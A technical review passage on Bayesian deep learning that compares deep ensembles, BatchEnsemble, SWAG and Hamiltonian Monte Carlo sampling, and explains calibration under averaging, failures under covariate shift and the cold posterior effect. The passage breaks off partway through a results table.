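$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}\bigl(y;\, m_j(x), v_j(x)\bigr), \qquad \pi_j = \frac{p(D \mid \Theta_j)}{\sum_k p(D \mid \Theta_k)}$$

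Each hidden layer counts in proportion to its evidence $p(D \mid \Theta_j)$, which averages over the output weights.

Fisher and Marzouk drew 200,000 hidden layers at random and counted how many had a share $\pi_j$ above one in a million. With ten inputs, up to 98% did at some network sizes. With 100 or 1,000 inputs and about as many training examples as hidden units, often only one did. At many other sizes, several hidden layers had large shares and made clearly different predictions, so an approximation based on one of them would understate the uncertainty. Drawing more hidden layers might fill in the gaps between the peaks and leave one broad peak, but a Gaussian around a single setting of the weights would still be too narrow for it.

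### Uncertainty that does not shrink

Randomly drawn hidden layers may all miss the best fits. Fisher and Marzouk therefore also constructed 1,000 hidden layers with the same evidence, which they conjecture is close to the highest possible. One of their methods relies on ReLU units outputting zero for any negative input. If a unit outputs zero on a training example, its input there could be −0.1 or −5 without affecting the fit, but the two versions can behave differently on a test example. The 1,000 networks often made distinct predictions, even at sizes where the random hidden layers had produced a single peak.

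In experiments where the number of inputs, hidden units and training examples grew in proportion, the variance of the predictions rose. Posteriors normally narrow as data accumulate, but here the number of weights grows faster than the number of examples. A network with 100 inputs and 170 hidden units has 17,170 weights, or about 245 for each of 70 training examples. If all three numbers are ten times larger, there are about 2,430 weights per example.

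This result is weaker than it sounds because the constructed hidden layers have equal evidence by design, so the training data cannot favour one over another. Their construction also uses the training labels, which a genuine prior cannot do. With random hidden layers, the variance tended to fall as the training set grew, although this could be an artefact of the finite list. The experiments show that a posterior can stay wide as data and network grow together, but not that it does so under the usual Gaussian prior. They cover only regression, and the paper gives only formulas for classification.

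### Deep ensembles

The usual way to cover several modes is a deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced in 2017. Several copies of a network, typically five to ten, start from different random weights. Each copy trains separately with the ordinary loss on all the training data, in a different random order. For a new input, the ensemble averages the copies' predicted probabilities. Five networks take five times as much computation as one in training and in prediction.

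In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) compared a deep ensemble of four networks with two methods that use fewer computing resources. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tested it on ordinary images and on images with the strongest level of artificial corruption, such as noise and blur. Disagreement in the table is the mutual information between the label and the weights, computed from the four sets of predictions.

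| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | ECE, ordinary | Disagreement, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted | Disagreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 94.1% | 0.034 | – | 55.8% | 0.323 | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 0.022 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 0.037 | 57.5% | 0.206 | 0.176 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.032 | 0.002 | 54.7% | 0.308 | 0.008 |

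The deep ensemble removed about four fifths of the calibration error on ordinary images but only a little over a third on corrupted ones. Its members disagreed almost five times as much on the corrupted images, but not enough to match the drop in accuracy.

BatchEnsemble tries to get the same benefit from little more than one network's weights. All members share a weight matrix $W$ in each layer, and member $k$ has two short vectors $r_k$ and $s_k$ of its own. Its weights are

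$$W_k = W \circ r_k s_k^\top$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries, so each member only rescales the rows and columns of the shared matrix. In this experiment BatchEnsemble needed 11.22 million weights, compared with 11.17 million for one network and 44.71 million for the deep ensemble. It saved much less training time, taking 61 minutes to the deep ensemble's 75.

When Zamyatin and colleagues tested BatchEnsemble, its members barely disagreed, and its calibration was close to that of a single network. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, the members almost always predicted the same class and had nearly identical weights, while the members of a deep ensemble differed in both their predictions and their weights. The original BatchEnsemble paper reported better results, using wider networks trained for 250 to 375 epochs instead of 75. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute much of that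 difference to network size, but they have not repeated their test at the larger scale.

### Whether an ensemble approximates the posterior

Wilson and Izmailov (2020) interpret a deep ensemble as an approximate posterior with an equal point mass at each trained network. They argue that a few networks with different predictions approximate the Bayesian average better than many networks near one mode. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose one draws $K$ modes at random from the posterior and $S$ networks from each. If a prediction varies by $B$ between modes and by $V$ within them, the average has a sampling variance of

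$$\frac{1}{K}\left(B + \frac{V}{S}\right)$$

With $B = 1$ and $V = 0.1$, averaging one network from each of ten modes gives 0.11, while averaging ten networks from one mode gives 1.01.

The calculation assumes that training finds each mode in proportion to its posterior probability, which ensemble training does not ensure. How often training ends in a given mode depends on the optimiser and the starting weights, and every network gets equal weight in the average, even if its mode is narrow and contains little probability. In logistic regression with weight decay, for example, the loss has only one minimum, so with enough training all members reach the same weights. The ensemble is then identical to the MAP estimate and just as overconfident, however little data there is.

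*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) defends the Bayesian interpretation differently. It shows that a deep ensemble is an exact Bayesian average under a prior learned from the data, which is a mixture of point masses. A prior chosen to maximise the evidence puts all its mass on the weight settings with the highest likelihood. Because those settings fit the data equally well, Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged. Being formally Bayesian in this sense does not make ensembles calibrated, since the earlier calibration guarantee requires the true weights to be a random draw from the prior. That is implausible for a prior concentrated on a few trained networks.

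*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) compared the predictions of several methods on CIFAR-10 with those from a long run of Markov chain sampling, using the total variation distance, which is zero for identical predictions. The distance was 0.172 for one network, 0.144 for a deep ensemble and 0.130 for SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the path of training. It was 0.107 for MultiSWAG, which fits such a Gaussian around each of several independently trained networks. By this measure, a Gaussian around one mode approximated the posterior better than single points from several modes, and Gaussians around several modes did better still. The sampling reference is uncertain, however, because different chains disagreed with one another.

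### More modes or more samples from each

Wilson and Izmailov found that their method, MultiSWAG, beat deep ensembles on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Later studies give less support for sampling within each mode. Holodnak and Wollaber (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Mode Exploration in Bayesian Model Averaging*, trained three types of network on CIFAR-10 and combined up to 16 networks at a time. They measured the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label, summed over the classes. Adding networks improved the score for every network type and method.

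Sampling within a mode helped little. Holodnak and Wollaber tried variational inference and Markov chain sampling on the last layer, and both mostly did about as well as the trained networks alone. Averaging the networks saved at each of the last ten training epochs gave almost the same score as using only the last. They conclude that these simple methods fail to find varied networks within a mode, but they do not conclude that such networks are useless.

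Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, ran a larger comparison on images, film reviews and molecules. They trained each type of network 30 times, built ensembles of up to 20 members and added a distribution around each member. The table gives the average rank of three of their five methods by test log-likelihood, where 1 is best.

| Number of modes | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
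|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained networks only | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| SWAG around each network | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace around each network | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

Adding a distribution around each network helped most when the ensemble had few networks. With ten or more, the plain ensemble was usually better on ordinary test data, but the version with added distributions was still slightly better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

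Jordahn and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. Drawing more than 200 samples did not help, and the members' shares came out almost equal when fitted to validation data. Narrowing the distributions, however, nearly always improved large ensembles. The researchers had tuned each distribution's width for a single network, and they suggest that such widths may be wrong for an ensemble, because averaging calibrated networks can make the result underconfident.

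### Why averaging calibrated networks overshoots

Suppose two classes are equally common and two networks are each right 80% of the time, independently, and always 80% confident. Both are calibrated. When they agree, which happens 68% of the time, their average confidence is still 80%, but they are right 94% of the time. When they disagree, the average gives each class a probability of 50%. The ensemble's average confidence is therefore 70%, while its accuracy is 80% if it breaks ties at random.

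The same thing happens in general. Code the two classes as $y = 0$ and $y = 1$, let $p$ be the predicted probability of class 1, and define

$$G(p) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - p)(p - \tfrac{1}{2})\bigr]$$

This is zero for a calibrated classifier, negative for one that is overconfident at every level and positive for one that is underconfident at every level. Apart from $-p^2$, every term in $G$ is linear in $p$, and the square of an average is the average of the squares minus the variance. For the average $\bar{p}$ of $K$ predictions it follows that

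$$G(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} G(p_k) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{Var}_k(p_k)\bigr]$$

Averaging thus always shifts $G$ towards underconfidence, by exactly the average variance between the networks. In the example, the variance is 0.09 when the networks disagree and zero otherwise, so $G$ rises from 0 to 0.029.

The formula also implies that the exact Bayesian average is calibrated, with $G(\bar{p}) = 0$, only if the individual posterior draws are overconfident on average by exactly the amount that their disagreement cancels. Nothing in ensemble training produces this balance, so an ensemble remains overconfident if its members are overconfident and disagree too little, and is underconfident if its members are calibrated and disagree at all.

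Rahaman and Thiery reported in 2021 that deep ensembles do not always improve calibration. Combining ensembles with mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images and their labels, could make calibration worse. They recommended correcting the confidence of the averaged prediction instead of correcting each member's confidence before averaging.

Seligmann and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show the same pattern. The table gives accuracy and average confidence in per cent, with the confidence calculated from their signed calibration errors.

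| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | Confidence, ordinary | Accuracy, most corrupted | Confidence, most corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 92.5 | 97.0 | 68.9 | 90.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4 | 94.1 | 73.3 | 80.8 |
| SWAG | 92.1 | 87.9 | 69.6 | 70.8 |
| MultiSWAG | 94.0 | 84.1 | 72.8 | 64.6 |

Averaging several networks raised accuracy and lowered confidence in every case. On ordinary images, this nearly calibrated the overconfident network but made SWAG, which was already underconfident, even more underconfident. On the most corrupted images, SWAG was almost calibrated and MultiSWAG was underconfident by eight percentage points. MultiSWAG's predictions were the closest of the four methods' to the sampled posterior, but it had the largest gap between confidence and accuracy on ordinary images.

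Ensemble size matters for the same reason. In some of Holodnak and Wollaber's experiments, the ECE was lowest with about three networks and rose as more were added, even though accuracy and the Brier score kept improving.

### Shifts in real data

Real inputs change in ways that artificial corruption does not reproduce, so Seligmann and colleagues also used datasets with natural shifts. For most of these, they fine-tuned networks already trained on other data. The table gives the ECE on the shifted test sets.

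| Test set | One network | SWAG | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal photographs from new camera locations | 0.140 | 0.117 | 0.019 |
| Satellite images from other years, worst region | 0.526 | 0.501 | 0.271 |
| Cell images from new experiments | 0.262 | 0.301 | 0.071 |
| Online comments, worst demographic group | 0.353 | 0.197 | 0.349 |
| Product reviews by new reviewers | 0.067 | 0.032 | 0.058 |

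On the three image tasks, the deep ensemble was far better calibrated than SWAG. It was also more accurate than a single network on all three. However, on satellite images from the worst region, its confidence still exceeded its accuracy by 27 percentage points.

On the two text tasks the ensemble hardly helped. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that all its members started from the same pretrained language model and stayed in one mode. A shared start cannot be the whole explanation, because the image ensembles also started from a shared pretrained network, with only the last layer initialised at random. SWAG had lower errors on the text tasks, but over all the online comments, not just the worst group, it was underconfident by 15 percentage points, while the single network's ECE was only 0.012.

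Combining an ensemble with another approximation often turned overconfidence into underconfidence instead of removing the error. On the animal photographs, a single network with last-layer Laplace was overconfident by 5.2 percentage points, and an ensemble of such networks was underconfident by 4.6. Seligmann and colleagues conclude that combining modes makes predictions less confident but not necessarily better calibrated.

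### One larger network

An ensemble also has more weights than each of its members, so its advantage might come from size. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared an ensemble of four 18-layer ResNets with one wider network. The ensemble and the wider network had almost the same Brier score, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. They also improved on a single ResNet for mostly the same images, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new set.

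An ensemble scores better than its members do on average because their predictions disagree. The Brier score of the averaged prediction equals the members' average Brier score minus the variance between their predictions, summed over the classes. For example, if two networks in a two-class problem assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the true class, their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, with an average of 0.26. The averaged prediction of 0.7 scores 0.18, and the difference of 0.08 is the summed variance. Abe and colleagues accept this identity but question whether disagreement provides anything that a better single network could not.

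The researchers tested whether ensemble members disagree more on unfamiliar images. The members disagreed more on shifted images, but each member was also less certain there. When the researchers compared images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, disagreement was nearly the same for ordinary and shifted images. But in their examples of exact Bayesian inference, the posterior variance remained higher on unfamiliar inputs after a similar adjustment. They conclude that ensemble members are not true posterior samples and advise caution in using disagreement to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

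They also plotted performance on shifted images against performance on ordinary ones for a large collection of networks. Ensembles followed the same trend as single networks in accuracy, NLL, Brier score and a squared version of the calibration error. An ensemble that does better under shift therefore usually does better on ordinary images too.

Despite these findings, a larger network is not a dependable replacement for an ensemble. Abe and colleagues matched their networks on performance after training, and they acknowledge that training one network to equal an ensemble is not always easy. Someone who already has a good training procedure can expect higher accuracy and lower confidence from running it several times and averaging the resulting networks. Making the network larger may improve only the accuracy, as it did in most model families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural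 Networks*.

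## Sampling the posterior, and why sharpened posteriors often predict better

When an approximation to the posterior predicts badly, the cause could be either the approximation or the posterior. Drawing weight settings directly from the posterior, without assuming a shape for it, helps show which. This sampling takes far more computation, but researchers have done it for networks of moderate size.

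### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats minus the log posterior as the height of a landscape:

$$U(w) = -\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w)$$

The weights are the position of a ball that rolls over this landscape without friction. Each iteration draws a random momentum $m$ from a standard Gaussian and follows the motion for a fixed time:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = m, \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = -\nabla U(w)$$

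The ball slows down as it climbs and eventually turns back. Its position when the time runs out is the proposed next sample.

A computer simulates the motion in small steps, which introduces errors. Exact motion would conserve the energy $H = U(w) + \lVert m \rVert^2 / 2$, so the change in $H$ measures the error. The algorithm accepts the new weights with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}}})$ and otherwise keeps the old ones. With this test, the distribution of the samples converges to the exact posterior as the algorithm runs longer.

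If the posterior were a Gaussian centred on zero with standard deviation $\alpha$ in every direction, the ball would swing back and forth:

$$w(t) = w(0) \cos(t/\alpha) + \alpha\, m(0) \sin(t/\alpha)$$

At time $\pi\alpha/2$ the cosine is zero, so a single iteration gives a sample that does not depend on the old position. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used this travel time for real networks in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, with the prior's standard deviation as $\alpha$. They found that most weights vary about as much under the posterior as under the prior.

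Their main experiment used a 20-layer ResNet and 40,960 training images from CIFAR-10. With a prior variance of 1/5, the travel time is 0.702, and they used steps of 0.00001, so one sample took 70,248 steps. Each step needs the gradient of the loss on every training image. With larger steps, each sample takes less computation but fails the acceptance test more often. In a trial, the acceptance rate was 72% with steps of 0.00001 and 12.5% with steps 50 times larger.

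The researchers ran three chains from different starting points and kept 720 networks. This took as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training, compared with 500 epochs for their ordinary networks. Each sample took about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU processors. They present the method as a tool for measurement rather than practical use.

No test can prove that the chains have covered the whole posterior, but one can check whether they agree by comparing the variance of a quantity across all chains with its variance within each. The ratio was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 test images, so one chain gave nearly the same range of predictions as three. The ratio was much larger for some individual weights, which suggests that the chains had reached different regions of weight space where the networks mostly make the same predictions.

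### Sampling with small batches

Cheaper samplers estimate the gradient from a small random batch of training examples. The simplest, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), repeats the update

$$w \leftarrow w - \epsilon\, \nabla \tilde{U}(w) + \sqrt{2\epsilon}\; \xi$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the step size, $\tilde{U}$ is the estimate of $U$ from one batch, scaled up to the size of the dataset, and $\xi$ is fresh standard Gaussian noise. Without the noise, this is ordinary training with weight decay. The noise makes the weights wander through the posterior instead of settling at a peak. Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) adds momentum and friction.

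Both methods skip the acceptance test, which would require the whole dataset. This leaves errors from the finite step size and extra randomness from the batches, both of which tend to make the sampled distribution too wide. A common remedy is a cyclical schedule, which starts with large steps to move farther, shrinks them to improve accuracy, saves a network and starts again.

### Accurate sampling on ordinary images

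The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10 and on corrupted versions of its test images. Results on the corrupted images are averaged over 16 types of corruption and five strengths. Agreement is the percentage of images for which a method predicts the same class as full Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). For HMC itself, agreement is between one chain and the other two. All accuracies are lower than usual because none of the methods used data augmentation, the random flipping and cropping of training images.

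| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | Agreement, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 94.0 | 70.9 | 86.0 |
| One network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 71.0 | 72.0 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 91.5 | 77.0 | 79.3 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5 | 88.8 | 75.4 | 75.5 |
| SGLD | 89.3 | 91.5 | 78.8 | 78.0 |
| SGHMC | 89.4 | 92.0 | 78.2 | 79.0 |
| SGHMC, cyclical steps | 89.6 | 92.7 | 76.4 | 80.9 |

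On ordinary images, HMC had higher accuracy and a better NLL than a single network or the deep ensemble. It also beat them on CIFAR-100 and IMDB film reviews. The deep ensemble agreed with HMC more often than mean-field variational inference did, although people often describe ensembles as non-Bayesian.

The methods ranked differently on calibration. The single network was very overconfident on CIFAR-10, while every other method was somewhat underconfident. The deep ensemble and mean-field variational inference were the best calibrated, and HMC's confidence was further below its accuracy. Since the exact Bayesian average is calibrated when the prior and the likelihood are right, HMC's underconfidence suggests that at least one of them is wrong, unless the chains missed much of the posterior.

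The individual samples were highly confident. For some test images, the probability of the true class jumped between nearly 0 and nearly 1 from one sample to the next, and only the average was moderate. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues suggest that this is why the prior variance hardly affected their results. A wide prior favours large weights, which push probabilities towards 0 or 1, and a flexible network can fit the training data with such weights. Widening the prior further changes little once nearly every sampled network is already overconfident.

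### Random weights on unused inputs

HMC lost its advantage on corrupted images, where it was no more accurate than one ordinary network and six percentage points less accurate than the deep ensemble. On the strongest pixelation, HMC classified 44% of images correctly, compared with 69% for an ordinary network. The effect on calibration varied by type of corruption. Cyclical SGHMC agreed with HMC more often than SGLD did on these images, and was also less accurate. Good results for approximate Bayesian methods under distribution shift may therefore come from their errors in approximating the posterior.

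Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, trace the failure to weights that the training data leave undetermined. The handwritten digits in MNIST have border pixels that are zero in every training image, so the first-layer weights that multiply them do not affect the likelihood. If the prior treats these weights as independent of the others, their posterior is the same as their prior, and each posterior sample contains random weights on the border. Ordinary training with weight decay sets these weights to zero, where the prior density is highest.

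Suppose a hidden ReLU unit receives 100 border pixels, each weight has a prior variance of 0.05, and noise in a test image changes every border pixel from 0 to 1 or −1. The noise adds a variance of $100 \times 0.05 = 5$ to the unit's input across posterior samples. If the input was −1 before the noise, the unit still outputs 0 in a trained network with zero weights on the border, but its average output over the posterior is 0.48, because ReLU keeps positive inputs and sets negative ones to 0. The errors therefore do not cancel, and later layers receive a distorted signal.

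In a two-class model that is linear in its weights, the random weights would add variance to the logit without changing its mean, so averaging would lower confidence but not accuracy. In a ReLU network, accuracy can fall too.

The argument applies to more than black pixels. If some weighted sum of the inputs is constant over the training set, the data cannot determine the matching combination of first-layer weights, which keeps its prior distribution. For example, if two neighbouring pixels always have the same value, the data determine only the sum of their weights. The difference between the weights stays random, and it affects the output when noise makes the pixels differ. In a convolutional network, the same holds for small patches of the image. Noise breaks these regularities, but shifting or rotating an image mostly preserves them, which is consistent with the sampled networks doing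 worst on noise and best on shifts and rotations.

To check the mechanism, the researchers added noise to test digits along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. HMC's accuracy fell sharply, but the ordinary network's hardly changed. Along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were similarly robust. The explanation also applies to deep ensembles, which average networks that each have near-zero weights in the unused directions. Weight decay provides this protection by shrinking these weights, which would otherwise stay at their random starting values.

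A better prior should help if this account is right. The researchers' proposal, EmpCov, gives first-layer weights a prior covariance of

$$\alpha \Sigma + \epsilon I$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs and $\epsilon$ is small. Directions in which the inputs never vary then have almost no prior variance. EmpCov made the sampled networks much more robust to noise and competitive with deep ensembles, while priors with heavier tails did not solve the problem. It did not remove every failure, though. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the average still did worse than one trained network.

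The calibration guarantee does not apply here because the prior is wrong. An independent Gaussian prior allows border pixels to affect the label as strongly as central ones, which they don't in handwritten digits, but this error never shows up on ordinary test images.

### The cold posterior effect

A different problem appears even on ordinary test inputs: sharpening, which can help mean-field approximations, often helps sampled posteriors too. With a temperature $T$ below 1, the sharpened density is

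$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \bigl[p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\bigr]^{1/T}$$

The result is a cold posterior. Setting $T = 0.1$ has the same effect as including every training example ten times and making a Gaussian prior's variance ten times smaller. As $T$ goes to zero, all the probability moves to the MAP estimate. In SGLD, one multiplies the variance of the added noise by $T$. (This temperature acts on the distribution over weights, while temperature scaling acts on the logits.)

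According to Bayesian theory, $T = 1$ should give the best predictions on average if the model is right. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found otherwise for two common networks. They sampled the weights of a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 1,500 epochs with cyclical step sizes and averaged the predictions of 27 networks. At $T = 1$ this average did worse than a single network from ordinary training. Below $T = 0.1$ both accuracy and NLL were much better, and even at $T = 0.0001$ the average beat the single network. Lowering $T$ also improved the ECE. For the second network, trained on IMDB film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

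Earlier researchers had often sharpened their posteriors without drawing attention to it, in one case through a programming mistake. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at $T = 1$. They called the benefit of temperatures below 1 the cold posterior effect.

The benefit of sharpening points to underconfidence in the unsharpened average, the opposite of the problem that averaging is supposed to solve. Take an input whose logit has mean 4 and variance 10, which gives an averaged probability of 0.858. For a Gaussian posterior over a linear model's weights, sharpening to $T = 0.1$ reduces the variance to 1 and raises the probability to 0.967. This lowers the average NLL only if fewer than about 8% of the predictions on such inputs are wrong, in which case 0.858 was too cautious. So if sharpening improves the NLL without changing any predicted class,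 the unsharpened average was underconfident. In the ResNet experiment, accuracy rose as well, so the average at $T = 1$ also favoured the wrong class more often than the sharpened average did.

### Inaccurate sampling

The effect could come from inaccurate sampling instead of the posterior itself. Wenzel and colleagues tested this with small networks on artificial data generated with weights drawn from the prior. In this setting $T = 1$ must be best on average, and it was with both their minibatch sampler and full HMC. On CIFAR-10, they varied the batch size from 32 to 256, and temperatures below 1 remained best at every size. They concluded that their sampler was accurate enough.

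Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues are less convinced, because the distribution that a minibatch sampler produces depends on its step size and batch size. They ran the published code with its default settings on film reviews at $T = 1$ and got 85.5% accuracy, whereas the original paper reported 81%. When they used full HMC on the same task, $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and NLL of the temperatures tried, though lower temperatures slightly improved the ECE. Sampling errors may therefore explain much of the effect on film reviews. On CIFAR-10, the same code reproduced the original result.

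### Augmented images

Data augmentation turned out to matter most in the CIFAR-10 experiment. The table shows the results when Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues switched it off in Wenzel and colleagues' code. They also replaced batch normalisation, which makes the prediction for one image depend on others in the batch, with a method that treats images separately.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, $T=1$ | Accuracy, $T=0.1$ | NLL, $T=1$ | NLL, $T=0.1$ |
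|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Separate | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Separate | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Sharpening the posterior improved predictions when the training data were augmented and worsened them otherwise, regardless of the normalisation used. With batch normalisation, augmentation added less than one percentage point of accuracy at $T = 1$ but six at $T = 0.1$.

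Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, explain that augmentation softens the likelihood. If training uses $K$ versions $x_1, \dots, x_K$ of an image with label $y$, each equally often, the loss for that image is an average over the versions. Its contribution to the likelihood is therefore

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} p(y \mid x_k, w)^{1/K}$$

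The $K$ versions count as one example. Suppose one network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on each of ten versions, and another gives it 0.80. Under this formula, the first network's likelihood is 1.24 times the second's, but it would be 8.4 times as large if the versions counted as ten separate examples. The posterior therefore still includes many networks that fit the augmented images poorly, and sharpening removes them.

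The best temperature is hard to derive from this. Setting $T = 1/K$ would count every version of a photograph as an independent example. The versions are not independent, so this would make the posterior too narrow, as with the coin toss recorded ten times. Kapoor and colleagues report that Nabarro and colleagues wrote down a valid likelihood for augmented data in 2021, by averaging the network's outputs over the versions, and still found a cold posterior effect.

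The effect can also occur without augmentation. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) found it in deep Q-learning, where a network learns to predict the future reward of each action in a game. They compared temperatures from 0 to 1 and got higher scores with colder posteriors, even in the game for which they had tuned their settings at $T = 1$.

### Labels with little noise

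Another explanation is that the likelihood assumes more label noise than there is. In regression, the modeller chooses a noise variance. If that variance is ten times too large, raising the Gaussian likelihood to the power 10 exactly corrects its effect on the posterior. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that the usual priors similarly imply too much label noise for MNIST and CIFAR, whose labels are nearly all correct. Relabelling these images would provide little information, and a cold posterior reflects this better.

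The softmax likelihood has no noise setting, but Kapoor and colleagues show what it implies in a simple case. Suppose every set of probabilities over $C$ classes is equally likely before training, and one then sees a single label for an image. The posterior for that image's class probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution, in which the observed class has an average probability of $2/(C+1)$. With 100 classes, this is about 2%, even though the image is in the training set. Raising the likelihood to the power $1/T$ changes the average to

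$$\frac{1 + 1/T}{C + 1/T}$$

With ten classes, this probability is 18% at $T = 1$, 55% at $T = 0.1$ and 92% at $T = 0.01$. A real network is more confident than 18% at $T = 1$, because its prior over class probabilities is not uniform and it learns from many images at once. The calculation shows only that one label is weak evidence under this likelihood.

*A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) attributes the mismatch to how people build datasets. If $H$ people label each image and the curators keep only the images on which all $H$ agree, the likelihood of a label is $p(y \mid x, w)^H$. The correct posterior then looks like one whose likelihood has been sharpened at $T = 1/H$. Under this theory, sharpening should help less when labels are noisy, and it did in Aitchison's experiments.

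On CIFAR-10, only the runs with augmentation benefited from sharpening. Clean labels alone cannot explain this, since the labels are equally clean with and without augmentation. They may still matter in combination with augmentation, which further weakens the evidence from each label. Kapoor and colleagues tested this by replacing the softmax likelihood with a Dirichlet-based one whose noise level can be adjusted. With the noise set low, the new likelihood at $T = 1$ matched or beat the cold posterior, even with augmentation. This is good evidence that the likelihood was at fault, because correcting it made sharpening unnecessary.

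### An unsuitable prior

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that a poor prior explained why sharpened posteriors predicted better. When they drew ResNet weights from a standard Gaussian prior, each random network put most of its probability on the same few classes for every image, which is an unreasonable prior belief about photographs. Deeper or wider fully connected networks also needed lower temperatures. However, changing the prior variance did not remove the effect.

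Other results make the prior unlikely to be the main cause in image classification. Wilson and Izmailov showed that a better prior variance avoids random networks that always favour the same classes. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tested three differently shaped priors on film reviews and got accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%. Fortuin and colleagues, cited by Kapoor and colleagues, found that neither heavy-tailed nor correlated priors removed the effect in convolutional networks trained with data augmentation.

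The prior seems more important in Q-learning. van der Vaart and colleagues found that trained weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and that a Laplace prior, which also has heavier tails, gave higher scores. The assumed Gaussian likelihood was also wrong, because the prediction errors were not Gaussian.

### Underfitting

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), a thesis that includes work by Zhang and colleagues, describes what these cases have in common: a cold posterior effect implies that the ordinary posterior underfits. The reason is easiest to see when one sharpens only the likelihood. Let $\lambda = 1/T$, and let $\mathbb{E}_\lambda$ and $\text{Var}_\lambda$ be the mean and variance under the density proportional to $p(D \mid w)^\lambda\, p(w)$. Differentiating gives

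$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}_\lambda\bigl[\log p(D \mid w)\bigr] = \text{Var}_\lambda\bigl[\log p(D \mid w)\bigr] \ge 0$$

Sharpening therefore always improves the average fit to the training data. If it also improves predictions on test data, the original posterior gave too much probability to networks that underfit the training data. Softened likelihoods and unsuitable priors can both cause this. Odgers and colleagues showed that sharpening can also help mean-field approximations because they can exaggerate the predictive variance even when the exact posterior is fine.

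The thesis also interprets a sharpened posterior as an ordinary Bayesian posterior for a different model. Wilson and Izmailov had argued that changing the likelihood was enough, and Wenzel and colleagues rejected that argument. The difficulty is that the powers $p(y \mid x, w)^\lambda$ no longer sum to 1 over the classes, so one has to divide by their sum. That sum depends on the weights, and multiplying the prior by it for every training input restores the balance:

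$$p(w) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{y} p(y \mid x_i, w)^{\lambda}$$

For two classes and $\lambda = 10$, the sum is 1 if the network is certain and 0.002 if it gives each class a probability of 0.5. So the new prior strongly favours networks that are confident on the training inputs, whatever the labels are. Someone who knows that the labels contain almost no noise might well choose such a prior, but for ambiguous images it would bring back the overconfidence that averaging is meant to reduce.

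### The case for sampling in 2026

Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in the position paper *The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, argue that sampling has become practical. Current methods first train several networks in the ordinary way and then start a sampling chain from each. They write that sampling now takes about as long as the initial training, whereas it used to take 10 or 100 times as long. In a small regression task, an ensemble needed 35 networks to match one chain of 1,000 samples, and took more time than the chain. They attribute much of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation and the likelihood, and do not consider it a reason to avoid sampling.

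They support their case with results from several studies on models ranging from image classifiers to a partly sampled Llama 3. The table shows the image results. Log predictive density is minus the NLL, so higher is better.

| Network | Weights | Measure | Comparison method | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11 million | Log predictive density | −0.30 (deep ensemble) | −0.26 |
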